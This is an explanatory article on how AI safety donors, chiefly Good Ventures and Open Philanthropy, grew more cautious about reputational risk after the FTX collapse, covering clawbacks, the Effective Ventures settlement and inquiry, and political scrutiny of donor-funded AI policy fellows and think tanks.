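# Reputational risk aversion among AI safety donors after the FTX collapse

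## The donors, the organisations they paid, and what reputational risk means

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, including global catastrophes. Outside companies and universities, much of the field depends on donations from a small number of very rich people. Several of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also had ties to EA. When FTX failed in November 2022 and its fraud came to light, the field lost one of its largest donors and EA's reputation suffered considerably. Over the next two years, several of the remaining donors became warier of grantees and tactics that could embarrass them or draw attacks, and some organisations lost funding or could not raise it. People dispute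 how far fear for reputation explains those losses, and most of those involved in the dispute either gave the money or hoped to receive it.

### Who paid for AI safety work

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the largest donor by a wide margin. It has no full-time staff and relies on research by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities in global health, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which covers a much wider range of causes, including AI. In 2023 Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, including $155 million for GiveWell's choices. It spent only about $4 million on other interests of its own.

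AI safety received a small share of this. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a LessWrong post that tallied grants from public databases, put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending at about $46 million in 2023 and $336 million since 2017, the latter being about 12% of everything it had given. The tally counts only work on the extreme risks of advanced AI, so a broader definition would give larger totals.

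Three other funds mattered around 2022. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's vehicle, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, typically around $25,000, to individuals and new projects. About 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so applicants who turned to it after Open Philanthropy rejected them were partly asking for the same donor's money again.

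By 2024 the Future Fund was gone, and Open Philanthropy accounted for $63.6 million of an estimated $111.2 million in the same tally, or 57%. Excluding the US National Science Foundation's programme and two funds set up by AI companies, its share was roughly 70%. SFF was next, at $13.2 million. The gap has persisted. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives about $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 and $35 million for SFF, though many of its figures are its author's best guesses. The two tallies sort grants differently, so the jump from $63.6 million to $400 million probably overstates the growth.

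Benjamin Todd, who had just helped to choose SFF's grants and was urging other donors to step in, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that organisations able to get Good Ventures money often drew 80% of their funding from that one source. An organisation with ten equal donors can offend one of them and carry on, but one that loses a donor supplying four fifths of its budget will probably have to let most of its staff go, whatever the donor's reason for leaving. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, acknowledged the problem in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), calling so much reliance on one funder "a structural risk". He added that being so disproportionately large also took up Good Ventures' time and energy.

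### From recommendation to payment

Open Philanthropy's staff chose the grants, but someone else paid most of them. Helen Toner, who ran the grantmaking process in its early years, describes the first half of it in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. A program officer specialising in one field finds a promising project and asks some early questions about what the money would achieve, who else might provide it, and what the risks and downsides are. If colleagues agree that the project deserves more work, the officer settles the details with the applicant and then seeks approval from senior staff.

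Open Philanthropy was already doing some screening of grants for risks to itself more than five years before FTX collapsed. By March 2017, it required senior staff to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, senior staff only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% without meeting either standard, but even these grants went through basic checks meant to keep out anything that created risks for Open Philanthropy.

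After internal approval, Open Philanthropy sends a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another holder of funds, which carries out legal checks and makes its own decision. Of more than 3,500 formal recommendations, over 99.5% led to a grant, and in most of the remaining cases the grantee had asked to cancel. This is weak evidence that Good Ventures rarely interfered, because staff have little reason to recommend work they know a donor dislikes, and the figure excludes projects that never got past a program officer. For the same reason, it can't be used to rule out a chilling effect, in which grantmakers or applicants drop work that nobody has forbidden because they expect the donor to dislike it.

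The donors also took part in governing Open Philanthropy. Its *Governance* page listed Tuna as chair of both its boards and Moskovitz as a member of both. In the spring of 2024, Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the two had become more involved, and that their views would now factor into some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. He also noted that Open Philanthropy had only ever recommended grants and did not ultimately control the money.

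US tax law also limits what donors can fund and through which organisations. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation can be tax-deductible, but the organisation may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. Open Philanthropy had affiliates of both types and warned applicants that a grant involving lobbying might take a few months to process.

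### What reputational risk is

Reputational risk is the chance that a grant lowers the standing of the donor, or of the donor's other grantees, with people whose trust they need, such as officials, scientists, possible employees or other philanthropists. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky described this worry long before FTX, in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). He wrote that in some fields outsiders might widely misinterpret Open Philanthropy's thinking, which would make it less attractive as an employer, funder and partner and so reduce the good it could do. His example was AI, where he expected some people to see concern as alarmism and hostility to technology, and others to see it as an obsession with technology.

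Reputational risk differs from the risk that a project fails. Open Philanthropy said it was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. An experiment that finds nothing seldom embarrasses anyone, but a project can work as planned and still cause embarrassment. Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped to buy, did get meaningful use, according to Berger. It also became a symbol of hypocrisy, because critics could mock it as a castle for altruists. Berger had not objected to the purchase because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution. He wrote that he had missed the harm to people and organisations that had nothing to do with the decision or the building.

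Donors can also be blamed for things only remotely connected to them. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that many people in San Francisco reviled him and Tuna for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. By his account, the only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin in later years. A public clarification helped a little. If his account is right, choosing grants carefully gives only partial protection, since no program officer could have foreseen what the group would do later.

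Grantees also have reputations to protect. Todd noted that many think tanks outside the United States do not want to appear to be influenced by an American organisation, which is one reason Good Ventures does not fund them or funds them only partly.

### Four other reasons to refuse

A donor can turn down a good proposal for reasons unrelated to reputation, the plainest being limited attention. By Berger's account, Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff running those programmes only doubled. Todd observed that small organisations and urgent requests are easy to miss under that sort of load.

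A donor may also turn down a project because it disagrees with the work and, after looking closely, decides that the money would do more good elsewhere. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had put too little into technical AI safety research, partly because it had trouble hiring senior people and was disappointed with earlier results. In hindsight, he thought the staff had been slow to revise that view of the results. These decisions also depend on how much money the donor has, since a donor with less to spend may reject a project it would otherwise have funded. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value over 2022.

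The fear that a tactic will backfire is harder to separate from reputational risk, because both involve making people angry. Berger wondered in 2025 whether avoidable "oversteps" by safety advocates had fed the political backlash against AI regulation, and said the original version of a proposed Californian law seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful opponents. A badly drafted bill makes such opponents regardless of who funded its supporters. One way to tell the two fears apart is to imagine that nobody could trace the grant. The donor would then no longer fear for its own reputation, but it would still fear that the tactic would backfire. The test works less well for the reputations of other grantees, because a stunt by one AI safety group can discredit the rest even if its funding stays secret.

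Other doubts concern the organisation's leadership, competence and honesty. These weigh heavily in Open Philanthropy's method. Toner wrote that when a person or organisation is strong enough, the staff do not worry too much about whether the particular idea looks strong to them. By the same logic, an idea that everybody likes can go unfunded because the organisation is poorly managed.

In real decisions these reasons are hard to separate. Karnofsky reported spending more than 70 hours on two blog posts that gave only a broad outline of the case for working on AI risk. A grant that looks strange to outsiders may need a defence of that kind, so a reputational risk can also take up a donor's attention. Moskovitz thought "PR risk" too narrow a label for what concerned him, and named energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources more finite than capital. The broader term is non-financial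 costs, which include reputational risk. Limited attention can also make donors more cautious about reputation. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure lost Good Ventures funding, claims in *Bandwidth rules everything around me* that projects had to be "obviously" low in reputational risk, presumably because nobody had time to look into the unclear cases.

A donor who refuses a grant for fear of embarrassment may find it more comfortable to cite limited capacity, and a rejected applicant would rather blame the donor's timidity than the quality of the proposal. Neither explanation is conclusive without other evidence, such as what the donor continued to fund at the time.

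### An illustration with invented probabilities

Some simple arithmetic shows why a large donor may be more cautious than a small one even if both have the same temperament. The probabilities below are invented, and only the $575 million is a real figure. Suppose that a $1 million grant carries a 1% chance of a scandal, and that a scandal would cut the value of the donor's giving for the year by 2%, because good partners stay away or officials stop listening to other grantees. The expected loss is the chance of a scandal, times the size of the cut, times yearly giving:

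- For a donor giving $575 million: 0.01 × 0.02 × $575,000,000 = $115,000.
- For a donor giving $5 million: 0.01 × 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $1,000.

The same project carries a hidden cost of 11.5% of its price for the large donor, who should fund it only if it beats the next best use of the money by more than that. For the small donor, the hidden cost is a negligible 0.1%. Even if a scandal were certain, it would cost the small donor $100,000, a tenth of the grant, compared with $11.5 million for the large donor.

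If a small grant is as likely to cause a scandal as a big one, its hidden cost is also the same. A $25,000 grant with the same 1% risk would still cost the large donor $115,000 in expectation, more than four times the amount of the grant. On this reasoning, a large donor would drop small, odd-looking projects first, including some it thinks are good.

Using Good Ventures' full $575 million as the base of the calculation is debatable, because $155 million of it went to programmes chosen by GiveWell, and a scandal over AI policy would not make a malaria drug less effective. Without that money, the expected loss falls to $84,000. But the $575 million covers only one year, and reputational damage can last longer.

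It also leaves out the benefits of candour. A donor who openly backs unpopular work may win the trust of people who value independence, and a gain of just 0.02% in the value of a year's giving would offset the $115,000. Harm to others is missing as well. If the small donor's grant set off a scandal that damaged the whole field, Good Ventures' grantees would suffer too, and the total damage would far exceed $1,000. The two donors therefore differ partly in who bears the loss.

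The hardest problem is that nobody knows how likely a scandal is. With a 0.1% chance of scandal, the large donor's expected loss is $11,500. With a 5% chance, it is $575,000, more than half the grant. Scandals are too rare and too different from one another for anyone to tell from past cases which figure is closer. A cautious donor can always imagine a higher probability, and almost any grant could embarrass somebody. In the passage where he regretted Wytham Abbey, Berger also warned that worrying about reputational risk can easily stop an organisation from making nearly any decision.

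## The FTX collapse and its effect on other donors

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the embarrassment came from a donor rather than a grantee. The FTX Future Fund, part of the company's philanthropic arm, the FTX Foundation, was nine months old. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) described the fund's field as research to "improve humanity's long-term prospects", of which AI safety was one part. Nick Beckstead, the foundation's chief executive, ran the fund with a team of four that included the philosopher William MacAskill.

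When the fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, averaging about $500,000 each, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). One of the larger awards was $10 million to HelixNano, a startup working on COVID. If the $32 million in the LessWrong tally is right, AI safety received about a fifth of the total.

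It is less clear how much of this money the fund paid out. The American Bankruptcy Institute wrote that it had "spent" the $132 million, but the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry lists only around $100 million in grants made. If the lower figure covers payments and the $160 million covers promises, more than a third of the promised money never arrived. That is a guess, because the entry gives no basis for its figure.

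The whole FTX Future Fund team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). A few days later, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts on the EA Forum as Molly, wrote in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that some grantees needed to know whether they could pay rent, or whether their organisation still existed. Grantees with a binding agreement could claim their unpaid grants as unsecured creditors, but she could not tell whether anything would be left for them.

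Grantees who already had their money might have to return it. *Clawbacks probably don't spend FTX grantee money*, a forum post from the same month, urged them not to spend it if they could avoid it until the law was clearer. Months later, The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that some beneficiaries had no funding, while others had funding but feared they would have to return it or wondered whether they ought to.

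Organisations with other income coped better. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, expected payments in April 2023 and April 2024 from another Bankman-Fried charity, but the charity put them on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would continue the work with other resources. AI safety groups that depended on one or two donors could rarely make the same promise.

### How a clawback reaches money already spent

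A clawback is a bankrupt company's legal demand for the return of money it paid out before it failed. A charity might have received $500,000, about the size of an average Future Fund grant, from an FTX company in April 2022 and spent all of it on salaries by October.

FTX's bankruptcy filing covered 134 companies. From then on, everything they owned had to go towards paying their creditors, and the estate (the bankrupt companies' assets, under new management) could try to recover some of their earlier payments. The simplest claims are for payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which began around mid-August 2022. These claims don't apply to the imagined charity, because it received its grant in April.

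The estate can also challenge a "fraudulent transfer", going back two years, or longer under some state laws. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code (GovInfo) gives it two main ways to do this. It can show that the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Or, without proving intent, it can show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money and was insolvent or in similar financial trouble at the time. A gift almost certainly meets the condition about value, as Business Law Today points out, since donors don't normally get an asset in return. The estate then has to prove little more than that FTX was in bad enough financial shape in April 2022, and it doesn't have to show that the charity did anything wrong.

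US law protects charitable gifts from the second route if they are no more than 15% of the giver's gross annual income, or if they are larger but fit the giver's usual practice. This exception applies only to gifts from a natural person, so a grant from one of FTX's companies doesn't qualify. It also gives no protection if the estate can prove intent to defraud.

An honest recipient may keep money to the extent that it gave the bankrupt company something of value in exchange. Useful research is not enough, because it does nothing for FTX's creditors. In the comments under Molly's post, readers debated a similar defence to the 90-day claims, and one cynically suggested that a corporate donor does get something valuable in return, a better reputation. That argument would have been awkward to make for FTX after its collapse in November 2022.

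The estate usually sends a letter demanding payment, though it can go straight to court. The charity can negotiate, fight, or do nothing and probably lose by default. If it loses, it owes the estate the $500,000 whether or not it still has the original money, so it has to pay from its reserves or from other people's donations. If it had passed the grant on, the estate could also pursue the people who received it. They may have an additional defence if they gave value for the money in good faith and without knowing the transfer was open to challenge. However, the American Bankruptcy Institute reports a case in which a judge refused that defence to two churches.

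This also put donors with no connection to FTX at risk. If someone had given the imagined charity $500,000 in 2023, the whole gift might have gone to FTX's creditors. A donor who waited for the legal position to become clear was being cautious for financial rather than reputational reasons, and would have had the same reason to wait if FTX had been unknown to the public.

Grantees had little idea how large the risk was. Molly wrote that the estate would "probably" ask for recent payments back. Another forum user had notes from a call with lawyers who thought such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. One reader pointed out that both could be right, because a demand letter costs almost nothing to send and does not mean the claim would succeed. FTX's new managers also had trouble working out who had received what. According to AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's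 Charitable Donations* (2023), the gifts had gone through so many sources and agreements that they were hard to tally.

In the end, the estate concentrated on the large recipients. *FTX Examiner Report*, by Molly, quotes an independent examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in 2024. The examiner found that FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest gifts were not worth the cost of pursuing, but Molly knew of many grantees who had received less than $50,000 and still got demand letters.

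*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the deadline for clawback suits passed in November 2024 and that the estate apparently did nothing to extend it. By then some grantees had lived with the possibility of repayment for two years. One small recipient replied that, with the deadline past, they had donated the entire grant to global health and poverty charities. Another, in New Zealand, was still waiting out a six-year limit under local law.

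### The Effective Ventures settlement and inquiry

Effective Ventures had far more to repay than most. Its two charities, one British and one American, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the giving-pledge organisation Giving What We Can and several other projects. In November 2023, FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement with the American charity (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). A month later, Robinson announced that both charities had settled and paid the estate $26,786,503 between them (Robinson, 2023, *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*).

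That was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million, and the American charity's was about $22.5 million. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019, according to forum users who had read the court filing. If the examiner's $70 million includes this settlement, as the dates suggest, Effective Ventures supplied almost 40% of it. Lightcone Infrastructure later reached its own settlement.

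Effective Ventures knew that the case could put off other donors. When the court filing appeared, one forum user asked whether ordinary donations to the Long-Term Future Fund might go towards the settlement, since the answer could affect people's year-end giving. Robinson said they would not, and that the money came partly from what remained of FTX's grants and partly from other funds whose original donor had agreed to this use. He did not name the donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. If he was right, a donor with no part in the fraud helped repay FTX's creditors.

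Effective Ventures may have settled because it expected to lose. One reader of the filing thought the charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 money. The same reader also found it plausible that the charity expected to come out ahead financially by fighting but decided that a court battle would look too bad. Only the second explanation involves reputation, and the settlement terms are consistent with both.

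Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the criminal fraud. This is somewhat reassuring, but Effective Ventures commissioned the investigation and has not published the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Robinson conceded that knowledge of crimes was not the only concern.

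By then the charity had tightened its checks on donors, expanded its legal staff and changed how its two halves worked together. Robinson gave no details of the new checks, so it's hard to judge whether they would have caught Bankman-Fried. He also announced that Effective Ventures would break up, with its projects becoming independent over the next one to two years. He wrote that FTX's failure had made the downsides of centralisation much more apparent. When many projects share one legal entity, a claim against that entity threatens all of them, including those that never took FTX's money.

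The British charity reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission for England and Wales on 19 November 2022, and the commission opened an inquiry a month later. The commission announced the inquiry in January 2023, in *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, and said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees. But the inquiry lasted until May 2024, so for about 17 months anyone checking the charity's record would have found an open investigation.

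The final report, the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), was mostly favourable. It found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly", set FTX's money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency to deal with funds that might be the proceeds of crime. The commission was more critical of the charity's conduct before the collapse. One trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, and it was not always clear on whose behalf they were acting. Both resigned during the inquiry. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and it had failed to follow its own financial policies as its income grew. The commission found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests.

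Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the Charity Commission's report as a finding of "no wrongdoing" and quoted its conclusion that the charity had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". "These things" were weaknesses in the charity's governance, which the commission mentions in the first half of the same sentence. In its press release, the Charity Commission (2024) said it had wanted to ensure that the charity had protected itself against "financial or reputational damage". The regulator therefore sees some attention to reputation as an ordinary part of running a charity.

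### How the damage reached other donors

Effective Ventures had taken money from FTX and shared two trustees with FTX's charitable arm. Moskovitz had no part in the fraud, but by his account many people failed to make the distinction. He wrote in the 2024 forum discussion that outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's [Bankman-Fried's] worldview".

Habryka had suggested that any new large donor should work through an organisation separate from Open Philanthropy, so that its grants would not reflect on Good Ventures. Moskovitz replied that FTX had been a separate foundation and that this hadn't protected him. If he is right, dividing grants among several donors protects each donor's reputation only when the public can tell them apart. People who think of "effective altruist billionaires" as a single group will probably blame all of them for what one does.

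He had nevertheless wanted more donors. When FTX appeared, he wrote, "it felt like plurality was happening". He thought two large donors were too few, but he took the second as a sign that more would follow, and he stopped believing this after FTX collapsed. He therefore lost a partner he had hoped for and suffered some damage to his reputation. He made these remarks more than a year after the collapse, while telling people who had lost funding why the cuts were justified, so he had a reason to emphasize outside pressure. But admitting that he cared about his reputation also exposed him to criticism.

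Moskovitz thought the movement should press any future major donor with "a more mysterious financial background than mine" to accept an audit, but he did not expect better vetting to solve the problem. He doubted that the next scandal would resemble FTX and predicted that people would again fail to spot it in time, because it is very hard to remove someone powerful without conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. A donor who believes this can't rely on screening and may prefer to have fewer associates.

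Another participant in the discussion thought FTX's grants had caused much of the damage. In this view, FTX had given money too quickly to projects that looked bad, some of which were bad, and this hurt Open Philanthropy's reputation by association. The participant expected new donors to be less careful than Good Ventures about the movement's image. More donors would then mean more grants that could embarrass everyone, so Moskovitz's hope for a wider donor base would conflict with his wish for fewer reputational problems.

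The effect of FTX is harder to isolate because the trouble over Wytham Abbey in the same period might alone have made Open Philanthropy more careful. Berger's own organisation, not Bankman-Fried, caused the harm he came to regret there. The purchase itself was not weird, as one forum user noted, so a grantmaker watching for strange ideas could easily have approved it. The sale was public knowledge by mid-2024, when another user wondered whether it was connected to Good Ventures' decision to leave some areas that year.

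Most of the evidence about other donors comes from their giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $30 million in 2023 does not look like a retreat, but the total doesn't show whether the fund became choosier about which projects to support. Moskovitz has been candid about his own reasons, but he may not be typical, because he was the largest remaining donor and so the most likely target for anyone still angry about FTX.

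### Less money and more caution

The collapse reduced the money available for AI safety. Over about seven months, the Future Fund had given to AI safety at a rate of roughly $55 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy's $46 million in 2023. Clawbacks then recovered $70 million from charities of every kind, including AI safety grantees. Open Philanthropy's assets had also shrunk over 2022, so it might have turned away some applicants in 2023 even if FTX had survived.

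A donor who is short of money should drop the projects that do the least good for their cost, while one who has become more cautious will also drop good projects that are awkward to defend, even if its budget is growing. In 2024, Good Ventures left several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, while planning to increase its giving overall. A shortage of money can't explain that decision, and greater caution fits it better. Fear for reputation is not the only other possible explanation, though, since Moskovitz also mentioned limited time and a lack of conviction about some of the work.

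The loss of FTX also made donors' existing caution harder on grantees. While there were two very large donors, an organisation that one found embarrassing could apply to the other. After November 2022 there was only one, and it had long screened grants for risks to itself. Some of the fear of embarrassment that applicants saw as new probably predated the collapse, but they could no longer avoid it by applying to the other large donor.

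## Press and political attacks on donor-funded AI policy work

After FTX failed, Good Ventures was the only very large donor left in AI safety, and journalists began to look at what it funded in Washington. In October 2023 Politico described a network of Open Philanthropy grantees in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Over the next three years senators, technology investors and the White House attacked the same donors and often the same grantees, but disagreed about what the donors had done wrong.

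### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI or biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements in government offices and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, talk to possible hosts, and start work if both sides agree. Horizon then pays them, usually $105,000 a year plus a health insurance stipend. Open Philanthropy hosted the first round in 2022, before Horizon was a separate charity, and funded it with almost $3 million.

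In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

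Bordelon also traced much larger grants to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for AI and biosecurity research, to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. It had also given $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies too. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. An Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

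The critics Bordelon interviewed thought the donors' money was steering Congress towards distant dangers and away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and weaker privacy. They also suspected it would help OpenAI and Anthropic, because a licensing system favours companies big enough to comply. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made both arguments. Tim Stretton, who monitors Congress for the Project On Government Oversight, said the AI industry was placing its own staff where they might write the laws that governed it.

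Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, even while it was hosting the programme. He called the idea that its staff, funders or grantees were out to make money "misguided", and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their small rivals. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both men pointed to similar fellowships, such as TechCongress. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows beyond the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

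Bordelon had good evidence for the grants, the placements and the personal ties, but much weaker evidence that the fellows had changed anything. Open Philanthropy had written on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs showed two of them inside a closed Senate forum on AI. But he identified no legislative text that a fellow had written and no instruction from a funder. Some of the placements had little to do with AI risk. According to Senator Young's office, his fellow worked on biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding.

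One Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, gives the critics some support. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This does not mean that the fellowship turned other candidates away, but the wording fits poorly with Levine's description of a hands-off funder.

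The clearest case of someone pushing a policy involved RAND, not Horizon. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said this was because the document was not final. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month, but nothing in the email suggests the donor asked for the proposal.

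The alleged commercial motive is the weakest part of the case against Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license AI companies, but if Open Philanthropy was backing licensing to enrich Anthropic, it had picked a policy that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed in June 2023. Moskovitz also told Politico that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. But an official deciding whether to trust a RAND paper can't inspect anyone's motives, and even the appearance of a conflict of interest can damage a donor's reputation.

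Unlike the Wytham Abbey grant, Horizon's funding paid ordinary salaries for a familiar kind of public service. Critics objected to how much Open Philanthropy was spending and on whose behalf, so a donor who dropped every odd-looking grant would still have been open to the same criticism.

### From Politico to Congress

Other journalists soon repeated the story, not always carefully. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Bordelon's sources did have a fair complaint about disclosure, since a lawmaker who knew of a fellow's link to Horizon could still know little about Horizon's link to Open Philanthropy.

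In December 2023, Politico described RAND's part in writing President Biden's executive order on AI. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that some RAND employees feared their institution had become a vehicle for effective altruism. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers complained that donor-funded staff were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

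In February 2024, another of Bordelon's articles, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, reported that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists. Each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. The donors' money looked enormous next to that of academic critics, but the industry had far more. By Lazzaro's figures, the five largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter, though this covered every subject and not only AI.

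Members of Congress had begun to react by 14 December 2023, when six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair and its senior Democrat, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They objected to the agency's plan to award money for AI safety research without open competition, and complained about the quality of research from outside groups. They did not name RAND, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two anonymous sources who said RAND was one of the intended recipients. One source, who worked on policy at a large technology company, said people were asking how RAND could take Open Philanthropy's money and then also get government money.

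NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made a decision. RAND may therefore have lost an easy route to a federal grant, which would make this the most concrete consequence of the early criticism. But the lawmakers' stated complaints were about procurement and peer review, and they could have made the same complaints about a think tank with no controversial donors.

On 1 July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies asking for documents about AI staff whose salaries came from outside government, and gave them two weeks to respond. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published his letter to the National Science Foundation, which cites Bordelon's October article in a footnote. In the committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Cruz named Moskovitz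 as a leader of effective altruism who was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and two departments. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy from the inside. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook, but the money came from his philanthropy, and Cruz produced no evidence that Facebook had any say in it.

Cruz's letter to Matheny of 13 September, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published, was harsher. He accused RAND of an outsized role in writing Biden's executive order, which he presented as part of a plan to censor Americans. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. In fact, the money had gone to the companies, as Open Philanthropy had given to OpenAI and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Cruz also asked for the name of everyone working at RAND who had been paid by another organisation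 since January 2021, which would have included Horizon's fellows.

Late in 2024, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had received Open Philanthropy grants, should have registered as a foreign agent. He cited its lobbying of lawmakers and officials and a conference it was hosting in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Wilful failure to register is a crime, so the request was a legal threat as well as an embarrassment. Still, Cruz was in the Senate minority in 2024 and could not compel answers on his own. The direct effect on the organisations he named was probably limited to taking up their managers' and lawyers' time.

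### Industry money and lawsuits

Meanwhile, AI companies and investors had started their own campaign. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico article, described a loose coalition led by IBM and Meta that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. One sign of its progress was a shift by Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman. He had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, but a year later he said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Safety donors lost ground here because a lawmaker wanted better evidence, which improving their image would not have supplied.

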